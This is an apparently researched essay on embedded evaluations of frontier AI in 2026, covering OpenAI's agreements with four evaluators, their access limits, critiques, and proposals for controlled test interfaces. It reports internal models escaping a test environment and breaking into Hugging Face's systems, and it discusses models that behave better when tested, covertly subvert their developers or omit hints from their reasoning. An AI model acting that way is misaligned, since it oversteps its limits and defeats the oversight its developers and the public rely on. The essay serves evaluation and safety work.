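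Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces this to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

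In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the companies. OpenAI then published its own principles, which included time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

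The first agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include training checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | What it may examine | Limits |
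|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
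| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and evaluation, monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

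OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. One of their four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable, which is close to the question of disclosure. The Apollo staff can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

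Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and can run some of their own tests on the models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

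Transluce's staff will have access to raw chains of thought, so they can plant hints and test directly whether the model discloses them. Goodfire's assessment is the only one of the four built around model internals, so it is the most likely to produce evidence about mechanism. But it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the public may learn the least from it, although Goodfire plans to publish some findings.

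### Employee-level access

The agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for acting without being forced to. But he thinks the company may be retreating from Altman's pledge, and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Apollo Research and Transluce both present their pilots as a first step, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access.

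In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for giving external evaluators more access. They have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo says such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally, which nobody can learn by querying a model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

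Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it does this kind of work. The argument is persuasive for risks inside a company, but weaker for the faithfulness of a model already in public use. A researcher who wants to know whether Astra discloses a hint needs its raw reasoning, but doesn't need to work at OpenAI or see its staff's messages. Employee-level access would help more with questions about how the behavior arose, such as whether training had taught the model to leave hints out.

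### Access and evidence

Getting inside a company doesn't guarantee useful findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of the promised access useful. In the investigation at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood Research worked on site and had unusual access to records of what the model did, but there was so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model, so they couldn't change a prompt and run it again, which is the basic test that any customer can perform on a public model.

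In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. As a remedy, it proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute.

A company might claim that its model's reasoning mentions at least 90% of the hints that change its answers. Evaluators could test this with access only to the model's raw reasoning, if they and the company agreed on the hints and on what counts as a mention. A claim that the reasoning "reflects how the model thinks" would be much harder to test, however much access evaluators had.

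### Running internal tests through a controlled interface

Companies have good reason to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and that those who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock, Williams and colleagues say that working on site exposes evaluators to more confidential information but allows stronger physical security than remote work.

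Evaluators can run internal tests without taking a copy of the model, through the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues propose. For NLDD, an interface could accept a question, a chain of thought and two candidate answers, and return only the margin. It could also return only the margin for a patching test. That would reveal far less per request than a full list of logits or activations. A user could still learn something from many requests, so the company might limit the number of requests, round the results and keep a log.

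Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A company that saw the planted hints in advance could train its model to mention those hints and no others. Encryption and secure hardware can protect both sides, but Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

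A few checks can help an outsider decide whether to trust the results. Patching a run with its own activations should leave the margin unchanged, and replacing the last layer's activations at the last token with those from another run should reproduce that run's margin exactly. The outsider can also compare ordinary answers with those from the public product. These checks would catch many mistakes, but a company intent on deception could pass them all with a different model. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for audits that can rule out serious deception by the company, and they say such audits aren't yet feasible.
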